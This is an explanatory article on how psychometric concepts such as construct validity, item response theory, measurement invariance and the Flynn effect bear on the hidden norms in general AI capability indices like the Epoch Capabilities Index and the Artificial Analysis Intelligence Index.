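# Cultural and time-bound norms in general AI capability indices

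## Norms, constructs and bias in testing

A general capability index is a single number that summarises an AI system's results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Forecasters extrapolate such indices, and commentators compare them with thresholds such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the point at which AI matches people across most mental work. Much of the theory for judging whether such a number means the same thing for every test-taker comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement. Psychometricians developed this theory for IQ tests, school examinations and questionnaires, amid long disputes over whether those instruments treated different groups alike.

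The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens the index to an IQ test, calls its scale arbitrary and describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves". A rise of 20 points therefore means that a new model is as far above an older one as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in whatever the benchmarks jointly measure. The ranking of two models can change when only one type of benchmark is counted. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported an overall ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

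### Constructs and norms

*Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, defines a construct as a general attribute that nobody can observe directly and that testers try to measure through questions that depend on it. Reasoning and general capability are both constructs. The chapter describes an imaginary coding benchmark that gives almost the same ranking on every run. Its questions come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that trained on that site. The scores are reproducible, but they measure memory for particular solutions.

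The lab adopts the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's strict condition that a test is valid for a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Correlations alone cannot show that general capability meets this condition. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but a single general ability and several distinct, related abilities can produce identical correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied the factor models that psychologists use on people to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and found a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. A rise in an index might therefore partly reflect an increase in model size, which developers choose and can look up without testing.

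A norm is the reference population, period or content used to interpret a score. An IQ of 100 is the average of the sample that the publisher tested in one country at one time. The time matters because raw performance on the tests rose for generations (the Flynn effect). The choice of people matters too. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age* examines whether general-population norms for the WISC-V, an IQ test for children, apply to sub-groups within that population.

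A norm-referenced score shows how a test-taker performed relative to others. On the usual scale, with a standard deviation of 15, an IQ of 115 puts someone above about 84 per cent of the reference sample, but the score alone doesn't show which problems the person can solve. A criterion-referenced score measures performance against a fixed standard, as when a driving examiner passes every candidate who drives safely, however many there are. The ECI is norm-referenced, with other models as the reference group. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ran a criterion-referenced test, giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and holding them to the organisation's standard for employees. None met it, including the two models at the top of the ECI. These results are compatible because a model can lead a ranking and still fall short of a fixed standard.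 It is a mistake to treat a point on a norm-referenced scale, say 180 (an illustrative figure), as a criterion.

### From ability to score

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The two-parameter version gives the probability of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the question and a its slope, meaning how sharply the question separates test-takers just below b from those just above. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is one half.

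Epoch AI fits the same curve to whole benchmarks, so that P becomes the expected score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. For a model with a capability of 150:

- θ − b = 150 − 145.4 = 4.6
- a(θ − b) = 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966
- exp(−0.966) = 0.381
- P = 1 / 1.381 = 0.72

The model should score about 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, it should score only 59 per cent. A 20-point rise from 135.4 to 155.4, centred on the benchmarks' shared difficulty, lifts the expected score from 11 to 89 per cent on ARC-AGI and from 31 to 69 per cent on WeirdML. On a benchmark that models at both levels have nearly mastered, the same rise would barely change the score.

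Ability (θ) and difficulty (b) enter the formula only through the difference θ − b. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty therefore leaves the predicted scores unchanged, which is why Epoch AI has to fix the scale to particular models. The formula also assumes that each benchmark has the same b and a for every test-taker, which can be false.

### Measurement invariance

The assumption has a name, measurement invariance, and a short definition:

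P(X | θ, group) = P(X | θ)

Once an analyst knows a test-taker's ability, also knowing their group should not improve the prediction of the observed score, X. The groups might be speakers of two languages, people born fifty years apart, or models from rival developers.

Suppose the ARC-AGI puzzles relied on a drawing convention that one developer's models had rarely encountered, which raised the difficulty for those models from 145.4 to 150. A model from that developer with a capability of 150 would score 50 per cent, while an equally capable rival would score 72 per cent. An analyst who saw only this benchmark and applied the common difficulty of 145.4 would estimate the first model's capability at 145.4, which is too low by the full 4.6-point difference in difficulty.

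Measurement invariance does not require groups to have equal averages. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, stress that invariance concerns people of the same ability, and that groups may still differ in how much ability they have. An unbiased tape measure, for example, still shows that adults are taller than children. Equal scores can also hide true differences, as Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) note in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*. This problem matters just as much but gets less attention. If one group is 5 points more able and the test is 5 points harder for its members (again illustrative numbers), the averages match exactly even though the test is biased. Average scores alone therefore cannot show whether a test is biased.

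Researchers rarely test the full definition. They usually break it into levels, using a linear model in which the score on each part of a test is

score = intercept + loading × ability + residual

The loading is the number of points that each unit of ability adds to the score, and it corresponds to the slope in IRT. The intercept is the score when ability is zero, and it corresponds to difficulty. The residual is the part of the score due to everything else. Leitgöb and colleagues explain which comparison can be made at each level of measurement invariance.

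| Level | What must be the same across groups | Comparison it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions measure the same construct | None |
| Metric | Loadings as well | How ability varies with something else, such as age |
| Scalar | Loadings and intercepts | Group averages |
| Strict | Loadings, intercepts and residual variances | Group averages, as with scalar |

Most mistakes happen in the step from metric to scalar invariance. *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) illustrates the difference with Kelvin and Celsius thermometers, which have the same unit but different zeros. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both, so changes can be compared directly, but the readings themselves cannot, because the same temperature is about 273 degrees higher on the Kelvin scale. Comparing how fast two groups of models improve therefore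 requires only metric invariance, but claiming that one group is ahead requires scalar invariance.

Wicherts and Dolan showed how bias can go undetected when intercepts are not compared. In 2004, Te Nijenhuis and colleagues had examined the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children. They found equal loadings and little bias on single questions, and judged the test highly valid for immigrant children, but they did not compare intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan reanalysed the scores of 196 majority children and 131 children of Moroccan or Turkish descent, all aged seven. They reasoned that if a gap comes from an underlying ability, the subtests that depend most on that ability should show the largest gaps. The scores did not fit this pattern. The gap on Verbal Meaning, a vocabulary subtest, exceeded two standard deviations, although it had the lowest loading of the three subtests for its factor.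 Learning Names, which uses characters from Dutch fairy tales, also showed a much larger gap than expected. In all, three of the twelve subtests understated the minority children's ability, together by about 7 IQ points. The Dutch education ministry used cut-offs such as 70 and 85 in selecting children for special education, so an error of 7 points could change whether a child was selected.

The oversight was common. Wicherts and Dolan cite a 2007 count by Wicherts, which found that of 69 studies in psychology journals from 2005 that declared invariance, only 16 had ruled out differences in intercepts.

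Strict invariance adds nothing to comparisons of group averages, and most applied researchers don't test for it. Some theorists have held that it justifies comparisons between individuals, but Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that even strict invariance is not enough when the score is a simple sum. A sum score reflects both ability and luck, so the best estimate of a person's ability lies between their score and their group's average. If the score is equally reliable in both groups, two people with identical scores differ in expected ability by κ(1 − ω), where κ is the difference between the group averages and ω is the share of score variance that ability explains. As an illustration, if κ is half a standard deviation, the difference is a trivial 0.05 standard deviations when ω is 0.9, but 0.2 when ω is 0.6. Ranking two AI models is also a comparison of individuals, although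 an index that estimates ability by IRT would need its own version of the calculation.

### Construct, method and item bias

Invariance tests can show that a comparison has failed, but they are worse at showing why. Van de Vijver and Tanzer sort the causes by where they arise. All of them are systematic, so the bias should recur if the study were repeated, unlike random error (He and van de Vijver, 2012, *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*).

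Construct bias arises when a test measures a different quantity, or only part of the intended one, in one of the groups. Being a good son or daughter involves more obligations in Chinese societies than in Western ones, including readiness to support one's parents financially in old age. A questionnaire based on the Western idea leaves part of the Chinese one unmeasured, and adjusting the scores cannot supply the missing information.

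Method bias occurs when a test measures the same construct in two groups but the way it is given favours one of them. The psychologist Robert Serpell asked British and Zambian children to reproduce patterns. The British children did better with pencil and paper, and the Zambian children did better with iron wire, which Zambian boys commonly used to make models for fun. A test using only pencil and paper would have made the British children appear more able.

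Item bias is bias in a single question. Van de Vijver and Tanzer's example is "What is the capital of Poland?", which is easier for pupils in central Europe than for Australian pupils who are equally good at geography. The question is fine in a survey of who knows that particular fact, where distance from Warsaw is part of the explanation, but as a measure of general geographical knowledge it gives the central Europeans an unfair advantage. Bias therefore depends on the purpose of the test and the groups being compared, so the same test can be fair for comparing Germans with Danes but unfair for comparing Germans with Japanese.

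Method bias is the hardest of these to detect from scores alone. The IRT curve depends only on θ − b, ability minus difficulty, so a handicap that makes every question 5 points harder for one group produces exactly the same scores as 5 points less ability would. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a critique of a checklist for analysing questionnaires, argues that invariance is not sufficient for valid measurement, because an influence that affects all questions equally goes undetected. It also argues that invariance is not necessary, because questions may legitimately work differently in different groups.

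The claim about sufficiency is correct, and it applies to the RAKIT. Wicherts and Dolan's figure of 7 points depends on the other nine subtests being unbiased. All the instructions were in Dutch, so a handicap common to every subtest could have made the true understatement larger. Finding such a handicap requires evidence from outside the scores, which usually means testing again in another way, as Serpell did with the wire. The claim about necessity is more contestable. It is persuasive for a questionnaire on self-image, where men and women may express the same trait differently, but much less so for a single number that people use to compare two test-takers' ability.

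### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance on a single question or benchmark, which analysts find by comparing groups matched on ability. Without matching, a group's lower score on a question may only reflect lower ability. If the group still does less well than equally able members of another group, the gap needs some other explanation. DIF is uniform if the disadvantage holds at every level of ability, which amounts to a different difficulty, b, for each group. If the disadvantage grows or shrinks with ability, the slopes differ. For AI, Stanford AIMS Lab defines the groups by model family, architecture or way of training, and lists a formatting convention or a quirk in how a model splits text into units as possible causes. People and models can also be the two groups. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some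 benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI. No single difficulty will fit both groups on such benchmarks.

Whether a question with differential item functioning (DIF) is biased depends on what the test is meant to measure. Wicherts and Dolan point out that a group difference in vocabulary is a genuine result if the test is meant to measure vocabulary, but a source of bias if it is meant to measure general intelligence. The same holds for a software benchmark on which one developer's models do better than their overall capability predicts. The extra points belong in an index of software engineering, but they overstate those models' capability in a general index.

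## Listing the norms built into an AI capability index

Epoch AI only loosely describes what the ECI is meant to measure, calling it a broad capability useful across many tasks. In practice, the definition depends on which benchmarks and models Epoch AI includes, what curve it fits and how, and which two models it uses to fix the scale. Each of these technical decisions introduces a norm that isn't visible in the final number.

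### Choosing the benchmarks

In practice the ECI defines general capability by a list of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* names 59, which together provide scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes scores for 32 from other organisations' leaderboards and uses scores that AI developers publish about their own models for the other 14. The subjects include competition mathematics, software engineering, chess puzzles and trivia.

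Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Each of these criteria is a norm. "Economically valuable" ties capability to work that people currently pay for, and "widely used" makes the selection depend partly on what AI researchers already favour. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to separate them, so the set of unsaturated benchmarks changes over time. Epoch AI also added older, easier benchmarks to widen the range of difficulty. Every score has to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out contests that rate models by Elo, the chess system for turning wins and losses into a rating. This rule also limits which abilities the index covers, because an ability affects the index only if somebody has built a benchmark that scores it on this scale.

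The index's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which says that its collection of 38 benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that paper, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product.

Before fitting anything, Epoch AI corrects the raw percentages. Guessing earns 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch AI rescales scores so that 25 per cent becomes zero, and a raw score of 40 per cent becomes (40 − 25) / 75 = 20 per cent. It makes a similar correction at the top of the scale for benchmarks with known errors. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43 per cent in its three lower tiers, so the highest attainable score was 57 per cent, and a raw score of 28.5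 per cent becomes 28.5 / 57 = 50 per cent.

When a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest. The index therefore measures each model's best performance, regardless of the resources used to reach it. Models with more published runs also have more chances of a lucky result.

### Admitting the models

Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's corrected scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Scores near the ends of a benchmark's range are weak evidence of a model's capability, but Epoch AI keeps them for models that qualify. It also leaves out models released before 2023 because it has too little data on them.

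These rules determine the reference population. A strong model that scored above 90 per cent on all but three benchmarks would have no ECI until someone tested it on harder benchmarks. A specialised model can qualify but get a low score despite excelling in its own field.

Most models have been tested on only a fraction of the benchmarks. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or just under a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. The fit assumes that the missing scores don't bias the results, but they do if developers publish good scores and withhold bad ones. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk. Its own evaluations and the independent leaderboards reduce it, because their results are published whether good or bad.

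### Fitting the curve

The ECI's logistic curve contains a norm about how much a gain on each benchmark is worth. Raising the expected score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) but about 35 on the equally difficult WeirdML (slope 0.08). Turning the formula round shows why:

θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

For a score of 60 per cent, the numerator is ln(1.5), or 0.405. A model with that score is therefore 1.9 points above the benchmark's difficulty on ARC-AGI (0.405 / 0.21) but 5.1 points above it on WeirdML (0.405 / 0.08).

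WeirdML has less influence on the index than ARC-AGI, because a chance swing of ten percentage points translates into more ECI points on WeirdML, which makes its evidence less precise. For a model near their shared difficulty of 145.4, and if the two benchmarks are equally noisy, each benchmark's influence on the model's estimate is proportional to the square of its slope. ARC-AGI therefore counts about seven times as much, or (0.21 / 0.08)². Nobody at Epoch AI chose that weight. According to Ho and colleagues, the slope reflects how widely the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. A designer who writes tasks of similar difficulty will therefore tend to produce a benchmark with more influence on the estimates for models at that level.

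The curve also determines which increases count as equal. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. But an analyst could stretch the upper half of the scale and bend the curve to match. The predicted benchmark scores would be exactly the same, but the two rises would no longer be equal. A logistic curve is a sensible choice because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape as models grow, but the scores alone cannot establish that its spacing is right.

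### Estimating everything at once

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together using Bayesian modelling. This method starts with a prior, which is a wide range of possible values, and gives more probability to those that make the observed scores likely. Each model's ECI is the average of the resulting distribution. Epoch AI publishes it with a range that, if the assumptions hold, has a 90 per cent probability of containing the true value.

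The priors for capability and difficulty are flat and wide. The prior for slopes allows only positive values, so the fit assumes that more capable models do better on every benchmark. The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power. This is a strength for studying trends, because a rise over time cannot come from a built-in assumption that models improve. But the fit also assumes measurement invariance without testing it.

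Suppose a model that specialises in coding beats its predicted score on a coding benchmark. The fit can raise its estimate of the model's general capability or treat the surplus as noise, which is estimated separately for each benchmark. If many models depart from their predictions on the same benchmark, that benchmark's noise estimate rises and its influence on the index falls. A benchmark that measures a distinct ability can therefore look like an unreliable measure of general capability, and the index gives more weight to whatever most of its benchmarks share.

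What most of them share depends on how people package tests. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty doubles its weight. Their original version minimised the sum of squared errors. If *s* is a model's score and *p* the predicted score, an unsplit benchmark contributes one term, (s − p)². Two similar halves contribute

(s₁ − p)² + (s₂ − p)² ≈ 2(s − p)²

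The questions and answers are the same, but fitting errors on them now count twice as much, so they have more influence on the fit. Much the same happens in the Bayesian version, because each half counts as separate evidence. Working with individual questions would avoid the problem, but many benchmarks publish only averages. MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with about 16,000 questions, supplies just one number per model.

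Epoch AI's list counts ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as separate entries, and does the same with OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. Each pair consists of successive tests with different questions, rather than one test split arbitrarily in half, but publishing a sequel still gives its subject a second entry.

### Fixing the scale with two models

Epoch AI converts the fit's raw capabilities to the published scale with its two anchors:

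ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

where C is the model's raw capability, C₁ that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and C₂ that of GPT-5. Take an invented model that lies 0.4 raw units above GPT-5. If the anchors are 0.8 apart, its ECI is 150 + 20 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 160. Now suppose that Epoch AI adds new benchmarks and refits, and that GPT-5 turns out to be further ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 1.0. If the new model is still 0.4 above GPT-5, its ECI is now 158. It has lost two points without any change in its own performance or in its lead over GPT-5.

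The choice of anchor can matter more than this. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and Ho and colleagues estimated their raw capabilities at 1.81 and 1.97. They estimated GPT-5 at 2.65 and the original GPT-4 at 1.60. Based on these estimates, GPT-4 would have an ECI of 125 with the June version as the lower anchor and 119 with the October version.

Changing the anchors never changes the order of the models, but it does change any statement in points, such as a forecast that some model will reach 170. The anchors have no error margins because their values are fixed by definition. Any uncertainty about the distance between them adds to the error margins of all the other models, and adds more for models further from the anchors. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors as models and benchmarks change.

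### An index with hand-set weights

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an alternative, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and discloses the weights it chooses. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General. Each category contributes 25 per cent, and each test between 5 and 15 per cent. The tests are mainly in English, and the firm reports performance in other languages separately.

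Some of the weights are value judgements. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, contributes 10 per cent of the index for accuracy and 5 per cent for avoiding hallucination, which means giving a false answer when the model should have admitted ignorance. Lowering the hallucination rate by 20 percentage points therefore adds one point to the index, as does raising accuracy by 10 percentage points, though a hospital might want to weight the two very differently.

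A model's total score depends on how the categories are weighted. Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who keeps a gallery of model designs, reports a total of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4, with scores of 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. With illustrative weights of 40 per cent for Knowledge Work and 20 per cent for each of the others, the total would be 29. If Science had the 40 per cent instead, it would be 23.

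Grading the answers introduces further norms. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, three AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the job of judging which of two reports has the better analysis or presentation. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to reduce favouritism towards related models, but the standard of good work still depends partly on which work these three companies' models rate highly. The reference point for scores can also change. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis set human experts at 1,000 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks. In September it anchored the scale to a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600, and in October it dropped the test from the index.

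The largest difference from the ECI is that Artificial Analysis replaces old tests. None of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 appeared in the same form in version 4.0, launched in January 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 in September, it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because the test was saturated. It also raised the weight of tests with private material to 40 per cent, to make the index harder for developers to game.

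The index averages percentages without estimating difficulty, so harder tests lower every score. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. Combining the two series would show a large drop in AI capability that did not happen. Raschka warns that score differences between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, and therefore stores the two latest versions separately.

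The ECI avoids such drops by using results from models tested on both old and new benchmarks to estimate how hard the new ones are. But this method means that scores for old models can shift when new data are added, and comparisons across years depend on old and new benchmarks measuring the same construct.

Some changes of norm have only a small effect. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade several of its tests and updated one of the tests. Scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

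### Is there one construct underneath?

An index can be useful without measuring a single construct. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, is a composite of five signs that need not correlate. It is justified because it helps doctors decide what to do. Artificial Analysis could defend its index in the same way, if the weights suit the reader's purpose.

This defence applies only partly to the ECI. Suppose one model has been tested only on coding benchmarks and another only on mathematics benchmarks, and the two abilities are unrelated. As long as results from other models connect the benchmarks, the fit will still place both models on one scale, but the difference between their scores will be meaningless. Comparing models tested on different benchmarks makes sense only if the benchmarks largely measure the same dimension.

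Early evidence suggested that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human ability. A general factor, a statistical summary of what all the tests have in common, explained 66 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. Models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tended to score higher on this factor (correlation 0.54).

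The two psychologists had also grouped the tests under four human abilities, but this part of their theory failed. HellaSwag, which they had classed as a reasoning test, correlated 0.95 with WinoGrande, a reading test, but only 0.45 with a math test they had also classed as reasoning. Their selection of tests may also have exaggerated the general factor, because nine of the twelve consisted of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They left open whether the factor was intelligence, which they associate with novel tasks, or only achievement.

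Kearns offers model size as a rival explanation for Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Kearns's own data covered 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The dominant factor in these data accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors explained, and model size predicted it with an R² of 0.474, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. Model size explains less than half of the variation in the factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The factor could also still be a capability despite its link with size, since larger models may score higher because they are more capable.

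Another of Kearns's results is a bigger problem for a single-number index, because it shows that how dominant one ability looks depends partly on a modelling choice. The dominant factor appeared when Kearns assumed a straight-line relation between ability and score. When Kearns assumed an S-shaped curve, as the ECI does, three factors shared most of the explained variance, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, even without any information about size. Kearns credits the size term with exposing the dominant factor as illusory, but the change of curve seems to explain most of the difference.

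In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard. They found a strong general factor that rises with model size, but rejected the structure with only that factor in favour of one that adds a separate factor for each benchmark. When they ranked the models by the general factor, controlling for size, tuning and submitter, the overall order largely held (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed there. Many entries on that leaderboard are variants of a few base models, so the figure may not apply to the ECI. Still, it is a reason to trust an index more for the broad order of models than for which one leads.

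If one factor is not enough, an index could instead report separate scores for reasoning, knowledge and so on. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such labels correspond to distinct abilities, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Benchmarks that shared a label generally did not rank models more similarly, and only summarisation was distinct.

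The answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. For pairs of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues measured how much better they could predict a model's answers by estimating a separate ability for each benchmark instead of one for both. They scored accuracy from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Using separate abilities raised this score by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. On this measure, two tests of "reasoning" had slightly less in common than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge.

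This supports a single index if the benchmarks agree because one ability drives performance on all of them. They might also agree because they are similar as tests. That would be method bias, and a common factor would absorb it undetected. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Desai and colleagues also did not remove the general dimension before looking for specific abilities, so they could have missed smaller distinct ones. And they used only tasks that a model answers in one turn, whereas newer indices include long, multi-step tasks.

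### Epoch AI's case for one number

Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that a single number captures everything, but they use one anyway, mainly for simplicity. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI that found a second component in the scores. It reflects strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

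The main argument for a capability index is that it puts models on a common scale. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, some within months, and many pairs of models have never been tested on the same benchmark. Without a common scale, people could compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 only by impression. The method also takes little work because it reuses existing results.

Ho and colleagues also argue that their capability estimates predict performance well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, a model's estimated capability accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in scores on average, although the estimates had been fitted to those same scores. For a stricter check, they compared capability with time horizons from the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. They fitted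 the relation on about 60 per cent of the models, used the rest for validation and reported an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62. Repeating this check today would provide weaker evidence, because METR's time horizons are now one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks.

This is a good case for using the ECI as a summary and a rough predictor, but it does not show that a single capability causes the scores, which is what Borsboom's condition requires. If the ECI blends several abilities, it is least informative about specialised models and about small gaps between the top-scoring models.

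### A checklist of norms

The norms built into any index can be listed on one page. The last column of the table below gives a possible way to check whether each norm affects the conclusion someone wants to draw. Anything the publisher does not disclose is best recorded as "unknown".

| Norm | What to write down | How to see whether it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The construct, or the decision that a composite should inform | Name a benchmark that would not belong |
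| Content | Each benchmark's subject, language, origin and date | Recalculate without each subject in turn |
| Reference population | Which models qualify, and which are missing | Loosen and tighten the admission rule |
| Missing results | Who decided which models took which tests | Drop the developers' own figures |
| Testing conditions | Thinking effort, tools, and best or average result | Retest some models under one common setting |
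| Scoring | Corrections for guessing and errors, and who or what grades | Regrade the same answers with another grader |
| Weights | Percentages, or the slopes, noise and number of entries that act as weights | Merge related benchmarks into one |
| Scale | The curve and the anchors | Refit with another curve and other anchors |
| Version | The date of the data and the list of tests | Score the same models on both versions |
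| Human reference | Which people, if any, the scores refer to | Substitute another group of people |

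## What rising IQ scores showed about comparing generations

Psychologists faced the problem of time-bound norms long before AI indices existed. For most of the twentieth century, each generation scored so much higher than the last on IQ tests that many researchers came to doubt that the tests measured intelligence.

### How Flynn found the rise

Each time publishers revise an IQ test, they test a new sample of the population and set its average score at 100. A population could therefore improve for decades and still average 100 in every manual. The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), which dates from 1949, was revised in 1974, 1991, 2003 and 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*.

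James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, compared generations by collecting studies in which the same people had taken an old and a new version of a test. Suppose, for illustration, that a group averages 100 on the new version and 107.5 on a version whose norms are 25 years older. The group's ability is the same on both, so if the versions are otherwise equivalent, the group scores 7.5 points higher on the old one because the older comparison sample did worse. Dividing 7.5 by 25 gives a rise of 0.3 points a year. Flynn's 1984 review of 73 American studies found the same rate, with scores rising 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978.

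In 1987 James Flynn extended his work on rising IQ scores to 14 countries and found gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation. Some of the best evidence came from armies, which gave the same test to nearly every young man year after year. The average score of Dutch conscripts rose about 20 points between 1952 and 1982 on a version of Raven's matrices, wordless pattern puzzles that many psychologists regarded as culture-fair.

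When researchers compare scores from successive versions of a test, a change in the test can look like a change in the people, because the versions contain different questions. Using an unchanged test avoids this, but its questions may become more familiar over time. The choice of method can affect the findings. *To g or Not to g?* analysed the scores of 1,187 American children who took one of three versions of the WISC between 1957 and 1999. When the versions were compared, the gains were larger on the performance subtests, which use puzzles and pictures, than on the verbal ones. When the children were compared by year of birth, the differences were modest and in the opposite direction.

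Later reviews agree fairly well on the overall size of the rise in IQ scores. Trahan, Stuebing and colleagues (2014) pooled 285 studies that used Flynn's method and estimated a rise of 2.31 points a decade, or 2.93 on modern versions of the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests, the two best-known American families of IQ tests. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined 271 samples of almost 4 million people in 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013, and estimated an overall rise of 2.8 points a decade.

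That average combines very different rates. Scores on fluid tests, which call for reasoning with almost no prior knowledge, rose by 4.1 points a decade, while scores on crystallised tests, which draw on knowledge such as vocabulary, rose by 2.1. From 1987 to 2011, crystallised scores grew by only 0.4 points a decade, while fluid scores still grew by 2.2. At those rates, a vocabulary test would have shown a gain of about one point over the 24 years, and a reasoning test a gain of about five. The gain on a composite of the two would have fallen somewhere in between, depending on how its designers weighted them.

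Over the whole period, the gains add up to about 29 points (0.28 × 104 years). Scored against 2013 norms, the average person of 1909 would have had an IQ of about 71, close to the usual line for intellectual disability. Flynn thought that conclusion absurd, and in 1987 he argued that the tests measured something only weakly linked to intelligence. Pietschnig and Voracek cite work by Howard suggesting that intelligence did rise, because top chess players were getting younger and the numbers of patents and scientific papers were increasing. But chess training also improved and there were many more scientists, so these trends are weak evidence about ability.

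### Testing whether the ability itself had risen

If IQ tests are measurement invariant across generations, a rise in scores reflects a rise in the abilities they are meant to measure. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues tested for this invariance in five datasets, three of them new.

| Test | People | Years compared |
|---|---|---|
| Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale | Dutch adults | 1967 and 1999 |
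| Differential Aptitude Test | Dutch pupils | 1984 and 1994/95 |
| RAKIT | Dutch children | 1982 and 1992/93 |
| National Intelligence Test | Estonian schoolchildren | 1930s and 1990s |
| Military draft test | Danish conscripts | 1988 to 1998 |

The method was multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits one factor model to both generations at once. The analyst first lets the model's parameters differ between the generations, then requires the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts as well. If the model fits markedly worse after either requirement is added, that equality does not hold.

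The step with the intercepts is the important one. If both loadings and intercepts are equal, then for a test with one underlying ability

average gain on a subtest = loading × average gain in ability

If three subtests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and ability rises by 5 units (illustrative figures again), their scores should rise by 4, 3 and 2 points. If the third subtest instead gains 7 points, ability accounts for 2 of them and something specific to that subtest accounts for the other 5. No single rise in ability can produce gains of 4, 3 and 7 points. In a model with several abilities, the same reasoning applies within each group of subtests that depends on the same ability.

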